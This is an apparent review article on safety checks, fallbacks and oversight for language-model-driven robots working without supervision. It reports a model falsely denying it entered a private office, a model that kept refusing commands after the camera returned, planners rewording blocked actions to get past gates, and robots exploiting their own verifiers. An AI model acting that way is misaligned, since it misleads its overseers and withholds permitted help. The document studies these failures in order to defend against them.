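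Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that expected choiceworthiness misses. Suppose the robot could ask a nurse to look in on the resident without mentioning the fall, and this option scores 4 under both views. Whatever the credences and scales, either reporting or secrecy has a higher expected score. Yet asking the nurse may seem the most appropriate action if the top-scoring option under each view is barely tolerable under the other.

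The argument holds only if the delegates are especially keen to avoid the worst outcome. Delegates who care only about their average score would reject this compromise too, because the lottery gives them averages of 5.5 and 4.5.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge a larger difficulty in deciding how many decisions the parliament should settle at once. If it takes them one at a time, the autonomy delegates can't give way on a minor matter, such as when to open the curtains, in return for keeping the fall secret. The robot may then make a series of choices that is worse than another series by the standards of every view. Settling all its decisions together would solve this, but working out such a bargain is impractical.

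Votes can also go round in circles. Suppose three views have equal credence and rank the actions as follows:

| View | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Report | Persuade | Keep secret |
| B | Persuade | Keep secret | Report |
| C | Keep secret | Report | Persuade |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer reporting to persuasion, two thirds prefer persuasion to secrecy, and two thirds prefer secrecy to reporting. The robot's choice then depends on which pair of actions it considers.

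The parliament may be most useful for finding new options. *Automated Parliaments* proposes using language models as delegates that each draft a response and revise the others' drafts to suit their own perspectives. A process like this might add persuasion as an option when the planner has proposed only reporting and secrecy.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Taking a majority vote on yes-or-no verdicts avoids scores, but the resulting verdicts may contradict each other. Suppose three modules consider whether the resident is at risk and whether the robot may intervene against the wishes of someone at risk. All three accept that the robot should intervene, by reporting the fall, only if both answers are yes.

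| Module | The person is at risk | The robot may intervene | Intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Even when every module is consistent, a majority can accept both reasons for intervening and still reject the intervention, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that treats all voters alike and all statements alike can guarantee complete and consistent verdicts.

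The three majority verdicts contradict one another if the planner receives them all as feedback, so the developer has to decide which votes count. The robot will report the fall if the modules vote on the reasons, but keep it secret if they vote on the conclusion. There is a good case for voting on the reasons. Whether the resident is at risk is a question of fact, which the developer can leave to the modules with the best evidence, and the robot can explain its decision consistently. However, it would then report the fall even though two of the three modules object.

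### Tests of voting between moral theories

Two research groups have turned such rules into working software. Both tested them only in simulation, without a physical robot.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained software agents by trial and error on trolley problems in a small grid world. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can stop it only by harming someone else. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes. The credences, or degrees of belief in each theory, come from outside the system, for instance from the designer or a survey of the people affected.

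In one version the agent has three choices:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is the natural compromise when X is large. Ecoffet and Lehman compared two voting methods. In Nash voting, each theory has an equal budget to use on votes for or against actions, and the system weights the votes by credence. The theories learned to vote tactically, using their whole budget on the action they ranked highest. The theory with the higher credence therefore decided the outcome, and the agent almost never chose the compromise. In the case of the care-home resident, Nash voting would lead to a report even if persuasion were available. Variance voting did choose the compromise when the credences were close, and did so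 more often as X grew.

Variance voting failed in a different test, which added a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people and scores −300 and −10 under the two theories. Neither theory would ever choose this action, but its presence often changed the agent's decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The extreme score widened the range of utilitarian scores, so differences between the other actions' utilitarian scores counted for less after rescaling. Nash voting did not have this problem.

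The same could happen in the care home. Suppose the robot can report the fall, keep it secret, or disconnect the resident's alarm button, which scores −90 on the welfare view and −10 on the autonomy view. Variance voting picks reporting when the alarm option is absent. Adding that option shrinks the welfare view's weighted preference for reporting to 0.12, below the autonomy view's 0.55 for secrecy, so the robot keeps the fall secret. This is a practical problem for planners that generate their own options, because a terrible option could change the decision even if no module supports it.

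Ecoffet and Lehman point out that no method can avoid every such flaw. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule without randomness must let a single voter decide everything if it respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options.

In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) had GPT-4o-mini judge actions from five moral perspectives: consequences, duties, virtues, care and social justice. For each perspective, the model divided a total belief of 1 among the possible actions. Software then gave less weight to perspectives that conflicted with the rest and merged all five sets of beliefs using Dempster-Shafer combination. The result served as a reward for retraining an agent that could already do its task, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

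One test had a simulated robot cross a grid of 64 squares to fetch milk, soothing crying babies and avoiding sleeping ones. In the other, a simulated car had to avoid collisions while rescuing grandmothers stranded in traffic. The journal version, *AMULED* (2026), gives these averages over 50 runs:

| Method | Crying babies soothed (of 5) | Sleeping babies woken | Car collisions | Grandmothers rescued |
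|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical training | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Full method | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 13.6 |
| Majority vote | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Plain average | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Care perspective alone | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
| "Moral agent", no theory named | 3.4 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |

Naming moral theories worked much better than just asking the model to behave as a moral agent. The full method's elaborate way of combining the theories helped much less. None of the differences in the table between the full method and a majority vote is statistically significant, and the vote led to fewer unnecessary lane changes. A plain average did clearly worse on the task involving babies but about as well on the driving task.

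The method treats moral theories as "sensors", which is a questionable analogy. A thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably faulty, but a dissenting moral view may be the only one that takes the resident's wishes seriously. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, adjusting language models whose moral scores deviate strongly from the consensus. This makes the verdicts more uniform, but it can also remove the disagreement that a rule for moral uncertainty is supposed to handle.

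Dubey and colleagues have not yet tested whether people agree with their system's decisions, and the "human" feedback in their comparison came from a program that followed ethical rules. They recommend the method for routine, low-stakes tasks, as a complement to human oversight. They mention care robots that must weigh a patient's refusal of medication against the duty of care, a conflict similar to the case of the fall. Their experiments provide little evidence about such conflicts, because the researchers set the ethical goals in advance and hardly any moral theory would favour waking a sleeping baby.

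## What the robot does when no person can answer

Most of the designs described so far leave their hardest cases to a person, but nobody may be available in a care home at night or on the Moon. The robot then needs a fallback action for when a check has blocked its plan or the verdict is unclear.

### Where designs rely on a person

People help at five points, and the robot loses something different at each if they are absent:

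| What the person does | Example | What the robot loses |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the scene | Typing object lists for *Inner Monologue* | Accurate input for every later check |
| Settles an unsure verdict | Answering KnowLoop, which referred 22% to 32% of its checks | An answer where the module is weakest |
| Confirms an action | Approving a handover when PACT waits for confirmation | Permission |
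| Approves the rules | Checking the safety chip's formulas | Protection against mistranslated rules |
| Supervises | Keeping an emergency stop within reach | A last way to end a mistake |

Approving the rules is the easiest of these tasks to handle without a person at night, because people can do it in advance. Cameras and image models can take over describing the scene, but they make more errors than people do. Human supervision is harder to do without. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, a gate checked every velocity command, but the researchers still supervised all trials and kept an emergency stop within reach.

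Technical means cannot replace a person's permission. A second camera can show whether a lodger is in the room, but not whether the lodger agrees to be filmed. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a checking model for software agents that can let an action run, ask a person or refuse. Under its criteria, the model should ask when a safety-critical detail is missing, when it is unclear who authorised the action, or when the effect is large and irreversible. In these cases, it should not treat remembered preferences as an answer.

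Asking too often is also impractical. Rachman, Lemon and Brady point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026) that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability makes 100 mistakes a day. By the same arithmetic, a module that is unsure about 1% of those movements produces 100 questions a day.

### Fallback actions

Stopping is the simplest fallback, and TrustAgent uses it when the planner repeats a mistake. Other fallbacks let the robot continue with more of the task. It can look again from a better angle, postpone the doubtful step and work on something else, or do only part of the task, as RuleGraph does when it drops the harmful part of an instruction.

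Sometimes the robot can remove the hazard. In an example from *EMBGuard*, a robot has to clean a sink that has an electric blender in it. The check flags the wiping step as an electrical risk and proposes moving the blender. The robot puts the blender on the countertop before wiping the sink.

A robot can also take steps that it is able to undo. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, built this into a system for a simulated lunar base, where a language-model planner directs a rover. Their software sorts actions into two classes. The rover may try a reversible action unless it knows that one of the action's conditions is false. It may take an irreversible action only after measurements have confirmed every condition. In their main example, a power unit has shut down, and the repair goes like this:

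1. The rover resets the unit. This is reversible, so a wrong guess about the cause costs only seconds.
2. The unit shuts down again because a module inside has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but the spare does not work.
3. The planner proposes taking a working module from a unit that is still powered. This would permanently damage the connector, so flight rules require approval from Earth.
4. The software finds the cheapest set of checks that would settle every unknown condition, and puts any with a deadline first. A reply from Earth takes 308.5 seconds and Earth sets after 925, so the request has to go out within 616.5 seconds. The next chance comes 13.4 days later.
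5. While it waits, the rover removes the failed module from the dead unit, which it can undo.
6. If Earth approves, the rover takes the working module and completes the repair. If Earth refuses, or the deadline has passed, the rover stops and names the action it could not take.

The system took no hazardous action in 21,000 simulated trials with accurate measurements. Always acting on the planner's assumptions led to a hazardous action in 7% of those trials. The system's caution added little time because it applied only where it mattered. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times when the conditions of every action had to be confirmed. In a separate set of 21 runs with unforeseen or successive faults, the system completed 20, while two conventional systems with pre-written procedures completed none.

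A proof shows that the robot takes no hazardous actions with any planner, but it assumes that every conclusive measurement is correct. As with the safety chip, a hazardous action would get through if a sensor confirmed a false condition.

The two-class rule will be harder to apply in a home. The lunar base had only two irreversible operations, removing a module from a powered unit and handing over cargo. A kitchen has far more, including cutting, pouring and burning. Huang, Wei and colleagues also assume that a reversible action changes nothing if the robot tries it when the required conditions don't hold, but a robot that reaches for a glass that isn't there may knock over something else.

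Waiting can also be irreversible. When the care-home resident asks the robot to keep her fall secret, the two-class rule favours silence for now, because the robot can still tell the staff tomorrow but can't undo telling them. But she could fall again overnight and suffer an injury that the robot can't undo.

### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback has to suit the moment at which the robot uses it:

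| Situation | Result of stopping at once | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A humanoid is in mid-step | It may fall on someone | Finish the step, then stand still or sit down |
| A robot is lifting a patient | The patient hangs in the air | Lower the patient onto the nearest safe surface |
| A pan is on the heat | The pan goes on heating | Turn off the heat, then stop |

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) includes a fallback in its safety rules for a humanoid. If the battery falls below 15%, the robot must sit down and refuse to move until someone has charged it. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, experts are still drafting an industry-wide standard, ISO 25785-1, for "dynamically stable" industrial mobile robots, which must keep their balance.

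The timing of an objection matters most in the patient's case. If a gate blocks the lift before it starts, the patient stays in bed, but if the objection comes ten seconds later, the robot is already holding the patient. A developer could therefore let the robot start only those lifts it can safely abandon at every stage. For now, Google DeepMind bans safety-critical uses of its planner, so the planner may not be used to lift patients.

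An absolute halt can also block the safer fallback. SafeGate allows no action after a halt, so if it stopped the robot with a pan on the stove, the robot couldn't turn off the heat. Such a gate needs a short list of actions that remain available after a halt, and someone has to test those in advance too.

### Weighing the risk of acting against the cost of stopping

If stopping has a cost, the robot can compare it with the expected cost of acting:

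expected cost of acting = probability of harm × cost of the harm

Suppose acting has a 2% chance of causing a harm rated at 1,000. The expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. If stopping would only delay someone's tea, a harm rated at 5, the robot should stop. It should act if the expected harm from stopping is 50, as it would be if stopping in the middle of a lift had a 5% chance of causing an equally serious injury.

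Looking again may be better than either. Suppose a second look costs 1 in delay, detects 90% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases. The robot stops if there is an alarm and acts otherwise. It stops in 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6% of cases and misses a danger in 0.2%, which costs 2 in expectation. The total is 1 + 2 + 0.116 × the cost of stopping:

| Option | If stopping costs 5 | If stopping costs 50 |
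|---|---|---|
| Act | 20 | 20 |
| Stop | 5 | 50 |
| Look again, then decide | 3.6 | 8.8 |

Looking again has the lowest total in both columns, provided that it adds new information, which a second picture from behind the same cupboard door would not. The penalty for delay must also be small. If it were 3 instead of 1, the total in the first column would be 5.6 and the robot should stop at once.

*CASEL* (2026) applies a similar rule to software agents. In its worked example, three actions have the same estimated probability but different consequences. The system runs one directly, tries one in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and sends one for approval. A gate based only on uncertainty would treat all three alike. A robot can test a movement in a simulator, but the test's reliability depends on how accurately the simulator models the room.

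#### Why the numbers are hard to supply

The decision can depend on small differences in probability. If stopping counts as a loss of 5 and harm as a loss of 1,000, the robot should act only if the chance of harm is below 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, a developer would need about 600 comparable cases with no harm. The developer can't rely on the module's confidence instead unless someone has calibrated it against injuries.

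Rating the harm of each outcome is even harder, because the rule needs an injury, a late cup of tea and an hour without help on one scale. The manufacturer could set these ratings, but it may have to pay for injuries and not for the hours a resident spends waiting, so it has a reason to understate the harm of stopping. A care home knows its residents better but has its own interest in saving staff time. Residents bear most of the consequences, but few could give a numerical rating to even a minor injury such as a bruise.

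Regulators could set limits that nobody can trade away, and the home and the resident could adjust the rest. Consent should be one of the fixed limits, because low expected harm does not make up for missing permission.

Fixed rules spare the robot the calculation because the people who wrote them have already made the trade-off. Bajrami and colleagues require the robot to slow to 30% of its top speed when a person is within a metre and to stop when a person is within half a metre. The rules are also ranked, so the robot does not have to work out which one matters more. The drawback is that they apply equally to a visitor walking past and to a patient the robot is supposed to be holding.

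### When the planner and the check cannot agree

A planner can keep proposing an action that a gate keeps refusing, either because the planner fails to find a permitted alternative or because none exists. *SafeOrchestrate* (2026) gives the example of a conveyor belt that must move forward when a robot arm is holding an item and must not start when there is an obstacle. If both conditions hold, the software finds no permitted action. Rewording the plan will not help, but giving one rule priority over the other would.

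In Bajrami and colleagues' benchmark, language models control a humanoid through tool calls. The main tests used sessions of 100 scripted commands with artificial sensor readings. In an early run, the camera was off, a person was close by and the operator's wording pushed the model to disobey the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in an endless loop, calling the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its reply, so the robot no longer responded to anyone.

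The team then limited every model to 20 tool calls per command. Gemini still reached the limit on 21 commands, mostly in two of its five sessions with a shortened conversation history. None of the logged calls broke a safety rule, but a robot that can only repeat "stop" cannot put down what it is holding. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that a separate program should watch for such loops.

A retry limit also reduces the number of chances for a dangerous plan to get through. Suppose a gate misses 5% of dangerous proposals and its errors are independent:

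- After 3 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³ = 14%.
- After 10 attempts, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

The limit should therefore count attempts at the same goal, or a planner could reset it by rewording the action. When the limit is reached, the robot should switch to a fallback that the developer chose in advance. It has to commit to that fallback, unlike the rescue robot that wavered.

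If a reversible action fails after relying on an unconfirmed assumption, the lunar system requires the rover to check that assumption before relying on it again. Loosening the rule instead, as LogicGuard does, is the wrong response. The lunar software also caps both the number of actions and the number of calls to the planner.

#### Ending a stop

A robot that has stopped needs a way to detect when the reason for stopping is gone. In four of five sessions with the full conversation history, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing commands after the camera came back, up to eight in a row. Bajrami and colleagues attribute this to the old "camera disconnected" message still in the conversation. With the shortened history, the problem disappeared, but the same model broke nearly twice as many safety rules. It is safer for ordinary software to read the sensor again and lift the stop.

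If the robot has to wait for a person, that person will need to find out what happened, and the planner's own account may be unreliable. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had Claude models control a simulated robot in situations designed to expose failures. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The record of a stop should therefore come from the robot's logs. The lunar system's final message helps because it identifies the blocked action and comes with a proof that no policy relying only on confirmed facts could still carry out that action on that mission.

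### Verdicts that arrive too late

A correct verdict is useless if the robot has already acted. Bajrami and colleagues allowed half a second for the robot to stop moving after its camera failed, and measured how long models took to deal with a command, including their sensor queries:

| Model | Median time | Time within which 95% finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 s | 13.0 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 s | 9.9 s |
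| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 s | 8.5 s |
| Qwen3 8B, run locally | 1.3 s | 1.7 s |

These are small, older models, but even the local one, with no network delay, took more than twice the allowed time. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 6 metres in 4.4 seconds. A verdict that the path is clear may be out of date, so it needs an expiry time, after which the gate should treat it as missing.

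Checks that depend on meaning, such as whether a bottle holds bleach, must run before the robot moves or at a planned pause. Checks against sudden events should run in the fast controllers. The 2026 survey *Towards Agentic Robots* lists designs of both kinds. The safety chip and RoboSafe check proposed actions. In CORE, a slower model decides which regions of the camera image matter for safety, and a faster program enforces the limits by filtering the controller's commands.

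Simulations can hide planning delays. Huang, Wei and colleagues paused the mission clock while their models computed, so the rover's times exclude planning time. That matters little for a repair lasting many minutes, but it matters for a robot holding a hot pan, because the stove stays on while the planner computes.

Hansen and Xu report that Google's current planner stopped a humanoid when a person was near and resumed only after the area was clear. The planner's estimates of when a key event happens in a video were off by 0.96 seconds on average. Faster computing would not remove this error, which could be enough to overfill a cup. For the previous generation, Google DeepMind described stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

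### What ASIMOV-Agentic tests

Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 with the Gemini Robotics 2 models, and its *Gemini Robotics 2: Safety Technical Report* covers the evaluations. The benchmark tests the planner as the program in charge of an action model. Parada names three abilities:

- refusing unsafe tool calls
- predicting whether a task is possible
- asking for human help when uncertain

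The middle ability would prevent some deadlocks, because a planner that recognises an impossible task can give up before it uses all its retries. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, test this in software agents by removing a tool that every successful run had needed. Systems of several agents were much less likely than single agents to carry on anyway, which gives some support for putting the feasibility check in a separate module. For robots, *AgentAbstain* (2026) notes that earlier tests of when to halt covered only a single kind of reason for stopping or a single type of task.

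Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article on a software vendor's blog, notes that the launch page gives no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and refers readers to the technical report. The article does list the planner's scores on two other safety tests:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
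| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

The improvement over ER 1.6, released months earlier, is very large. Both tests are relevant to unattended work, since a robot alone with a resident has to obey its limits and notice people. But neither measures what the planner does when it is unsure, and high scores on them don't show how well it would do on the three abilities in ASIMOV-Agentic. Google has since released a newer action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

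Even a perfect score for requesting help would leave open what happens when no one answers. Asking a person is still the tested way for a robot to handle uncertainty. KnowLoop and KnowNo both improved results on real robots, and both had someone there to reply. The lunar system is the most developed alternative, but its rover has worked only in simulation and still needs permission from Earth for its most dangerous step.

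## Whether the checks are reliable enough to run unattended

A checking module that does well in tests can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm in a home, because nearly everything a household robot plans is harmless. Suppose a robot makes 100,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous. Its module catches 95% of the dangerous plans and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones:

- Dangerous plans caught: 100 × 0.95 = 95
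- Dangerous plans missed: 100 − 95 = 5
- Harmless plans stopped: 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995

The module raises 5,090 alarms, and only 95 of them are real. The same module would look much better in a benchmark, where dangerous cases are common:

| Dangerous plans per 100,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
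| 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

At 100 plans a day, the robot in the last row would stop unnecessarily about five times a day. It would stop for a real danger every ten or eleven days, and carry out a dangerous plan about every 200 days. Many of those dangerous plans would hurt nobody, but 1,000 such robots would carry out about five dangerous plans a day.

A person nearby could check each alarm and tell the robot to continue. If nobody is there, every alarm triggers the fallback action, and an owner who keeps coming home to half-sorted laundry has a reason to switch the module off.

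A second module could check each alarm, and the robot would stop only if both modules judged the plan dangerous. If the second module had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, alarms would fall from 5,090 to about 340, of which about 27% would be real. But the robot would miss about 10 dangerous plans instead of 5, and two language models would probably share some false alarms.

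### What ASIMOV-2.0 found

The error rates in this example are round numbers. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, measured real ones with ASIMOV-2.0, Google DeepMind's second benchmark of semantic safety. It has three parts:

| Test | Size | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenes | Name the likeliest injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action |
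| Constraints | 164 images, each with a limit on the robot | Point to the objects that the robot may handle |
| Video | 287 clips of 5 to 10 seconds | Judge whether someone could get hurt, and find the last moment at which a robot could prevent it |

The injury scenes come from US hospital reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother at once. A typical constraint is that the robot can't lift anything over 20 kilograms. One model wrote the scenes, another criticised the drafts, and human raters supplied the correct answers. The team dropped cases where the raters disagreed too much, so the benchmark leaves out many of the doubtful cases that would be hardest for an unattended robot.

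The models dated from September 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified the most likely injury in the written scenes 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse on the questions most relevant to a safety gate, where the top scores were 74% for judging how an action would change the risk and 66% for judging how severe the most likely injury would then be. Smaller models, which are fast enough to check every step, mostly scored even lower.

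Accuracy at recognising risks was lower on video than on text, by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, but only modestly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's estimates of the last moment to intervene were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and were within half a second in 56% of the clips.

The constraints test gave the worst results. A model failed an item if it pointed to any forbidden object, and failure rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. Limits on what the gripper could hold caused the most errors. These results show that a model can be given a rule and still fail to apply it to what the camera shows. The rates do not estimate how often a robot would break a limit in an ordinary kitchen, because every test image contained at least one forbidden object.

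#### The effect of safety training

Jindal and colleagues then trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an earlier version of Google's planner, on 200 more images with constraints. The examples taught the model to list every object and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before pointing. A second round of training penalised it for pointing to forbidden objects.

The trained model had a lower violation rate than any of the major models, even when those reasoned before answering. Training also halved the length of its reasoning. Its general pointing accuracy did not change significantly, which suggests that it did not avoid violations by hardly pointing at anything. The result is encouraging for so few examples, but the training images came from the same process as the test images, so the gain may be smaller in a real home.

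### Results for newer models

Google has since reported progress, but the results are hard to compare with the 2025 figures. Graesser and Xu (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google's robotics planners were better than the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving injury risks, by 6% in text and 10% in video. They also reported that version 1.6 followed physical safety limits much better than version 1.5.

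Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 97.9% for following safety instructions in July, but this score may not be comparable with the 2025 results. ER 1.6 scored only 47.2% on the same test, although Graesser and Xu had described that model's accuracy on the text part of such a test as very high. The July score may therefore come from a harder version of the test, or combine its parts differently.

A score of 97.9% still means about 2 failures in every 100 test items. A single accuracy figure, such as ER 2's 93.0% for detecting people within a metre, does not distinguish missed people, which would make an unattended robot dangerous, from false detections, which would only make it annoying.

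Utomo notes that Google's streaming service for the planner accepts one image per second. Someone walking at an ordinary pace can cross the one-metre zone in the time between images.

### Why frequent verdicts are weaker evidence

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 verifiers, their term for any method that scores a robot's behaviour. They compare them on two properties. Availability is how cheap, early and frequent the verdicts are, and credibility is how much a good score reveals about the task. They find that credibility falls as availability rises:

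| Source of the verdict | Availability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Low, because people's time is expensive | The most direct link to what people want, though people can disagree |
| Written rules and proofs | High once the robot's state is known | Strong if the rules and the recorded state are right |
| A trained model | High, even at every step | Depends on how well its training carries over to new cases |
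| The planner's own signals, such as its uncertainty | Highest, at almost no extra cost | Indirect, because they describe the planner and not the task |

Across designs, the checks that are easiest to run tend to be the hardest to trust. Written rules are an exception in a simulator, where they are both easy to run and highly credible, but on a real robot, the effort shifts to finding out where everything is. An unattended robot needs verdicts at every step and cannot get them from a person, so it has to rely on the kinds of checks that are least trustworthy.

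#### Three ways to validate a check

Wan and colleagues found three ways of measuring a verifier's errors. The most common is to compare its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of recordings. Studies usually report the agreement rate without the labelers' error rate or a margin of error. If a module catches 95 of 100 dangerous plans, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The agreement rate also applies only to the kind of recording tested. One verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real videos and AI-generated videos of the same tasks.

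Researchers can also train a robot with a verifier and measure how much the robot improves. This comes closer to what matters, but few papers report it because each measurement needs a training run. The nearest equivalent for a gate is to run the same robot with and without the gate and count the harm, as Zhu and colleagues did with LEASH.

The most demanding way to test a verifier is to search for cases it wrongly approves. This matters for gates because a planner that keeps revising a blocked plan is in effect running such a search, so errors that are rare in a random sample may turn up often. People can also mislead a checking module on purpose. None of the agreement rates in the survey came from cases selected to fool the verifier, so they probably overstate how well a gate would do.

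#### Nine figures to report

Wan and colleagues ask authors to report nine figures. The last three are for verifiers that a robot trains against or that act as gates.

| Figure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Number of independent runs | The count behind every success rate |
| Errors by type | Wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately |
| Type of run | Whether a person, a script or the robot's own planner produced it |
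| Agreement with people | The rate, and how often two people agree with each other |
| Calibration | The gap between the score and the actual success rate |
| Transfer | The extra error on a robot the verifier was not trained on |
| Confirmed gain | The share of an improvement that other verifiers also find |
| Change during training | The error on the robot's behaviour before and after training |
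| Errors under search | Bad cases that a deliberate search gets past the verifier |

Suppose training raises a robot's score from 60 to 90 according to the verifier it trained with, but only from 60 to 69 according to a panel of other verifiers. The confirmed gain is then 9 ÷ 30 = 30%, and the rest may come from the robot learning to exploit its own verifier's flaws. Wan and colleagues note that no one in robotics has yet run the last test, the deliberate search, on a trained verifier.

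### How much testing a safety standard implies

Jindal and colleagues hope that better models will eventually meet two existing standards for equipment that has to prevent accidents, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function in regular use, each level limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures, which are those that leave the function unable to protect people when needed.

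To show by testing alone that a failure rate is below a limit, a developer has to run the system long enough that a worse system would almost certainly have failed. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is:

P(no failures) = e^(−rate × hours)

To show with 95% confidence that the dangerous failure rate is below a given limit, the test must be long enough that a system failing at exactly that limit would have at most a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. This requires the limit multiplied by the test hours to be at least ln 20, or about 3. For a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, the test must therefore run for about three million hours without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

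| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 125 days |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34 years |

The module in the opening example missed a dangerous plan about every 200 days, or once in 4,800 hours for a robot that is always on. That rate is about 21 times the limit for the lowest level. To get under the limit, the module would have to miss fewer than 0.24% of dangerous plans instead of 5%. Showing this would take about 1,250 dangerous test plans with no misses, but the three parts of ASIMOV-2.0 have only 770 items in total, many of them harmless.

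This comparison is somewhat too strict. The standard has a separate scale for functions needed no more than once a year, and a 5% miss rate would meet the lowest level on that scale. A robot may also have other protection, such as a force limit, so the semantic check does not have to meet the whole target alone.

Engineers of conventional safety equipment rarely rely on testing alone. They estimate hardware failure rates from data on each component and limit software errors through strict development methods. Neither approach transfers easily to a language model, because its wrong verdicts do not come from a worn part or a line of code that a reviewer can find. Checks that use a language model therefore depend more on testing than conventional equipment does.

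### Why misses go unrecorded

Counting failure-free hours works only if somebody notices the failures. A false alarm stops the robot and leaves the task unfinished, but a miss usually leaves no trace. For example, if a robot puts a knife on a table near a child and the child doesn't touch it, the log shows a completed task.

After 100,000 unattended plans, the robot's record could contain thousands of false alarms and no misses, because misses go unrecorded. A developer who used this record to improve the module would conclude that it was too strict and loosen it, which would cause more misses.

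The robot's own reports of success are not reliable enough to replace supervision. According to the survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, success detectors are biased towards reporting success. In Utomo's copy of Google's results, ER 2 detected success from video with 82.4% accuracy. This was the best of the five models compared, but it would still leave many wrong entries in a log.

Checking a random sample of the approved plans by hand would be unlikely to reveal a dangerous one unless the sample were very large. In the example, the module approved 94,910 plans, 5 of them dangerous. A reviewer who examined 1,000 at random would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to examine about 43,000.

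A more efficient test is to give the module plans known to be dangerous while the robot stands still, and count how many the module approves. This measures misses directly, but only for dangers that someone thought to include. Hospital reports can suggest household accidents to test, but not ethical wrongs.

### Why a new setting calls for new tests

Test results apply only to the robot, software and surroundings tested. In Alt's experiment, the overall share of unsafe runs rose from 14% in chat to 47% on the simulated arm, and the increase came from the three models with downloadable weights. A developer could not have predicted from the chat results which models would become more dangerous on the arm.

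Planners can also behave differently on a real robot than in a simulator. Zhu and colleagues found that some planners worked smoothly around simulated people but became overly cautious around real ones. Too much caution is safer than too little, but it means that false-alarm rates measured in a simulator may be lower than those on a real robot.

A model's performance also depends on the software around it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra's success rate on one set of 42 simulated tasks ranges from 22% to 85%, depending on that software and the test procedure. These figures measure competence, not safety, but a check is part of the same software, and its error rate could vary just as much.

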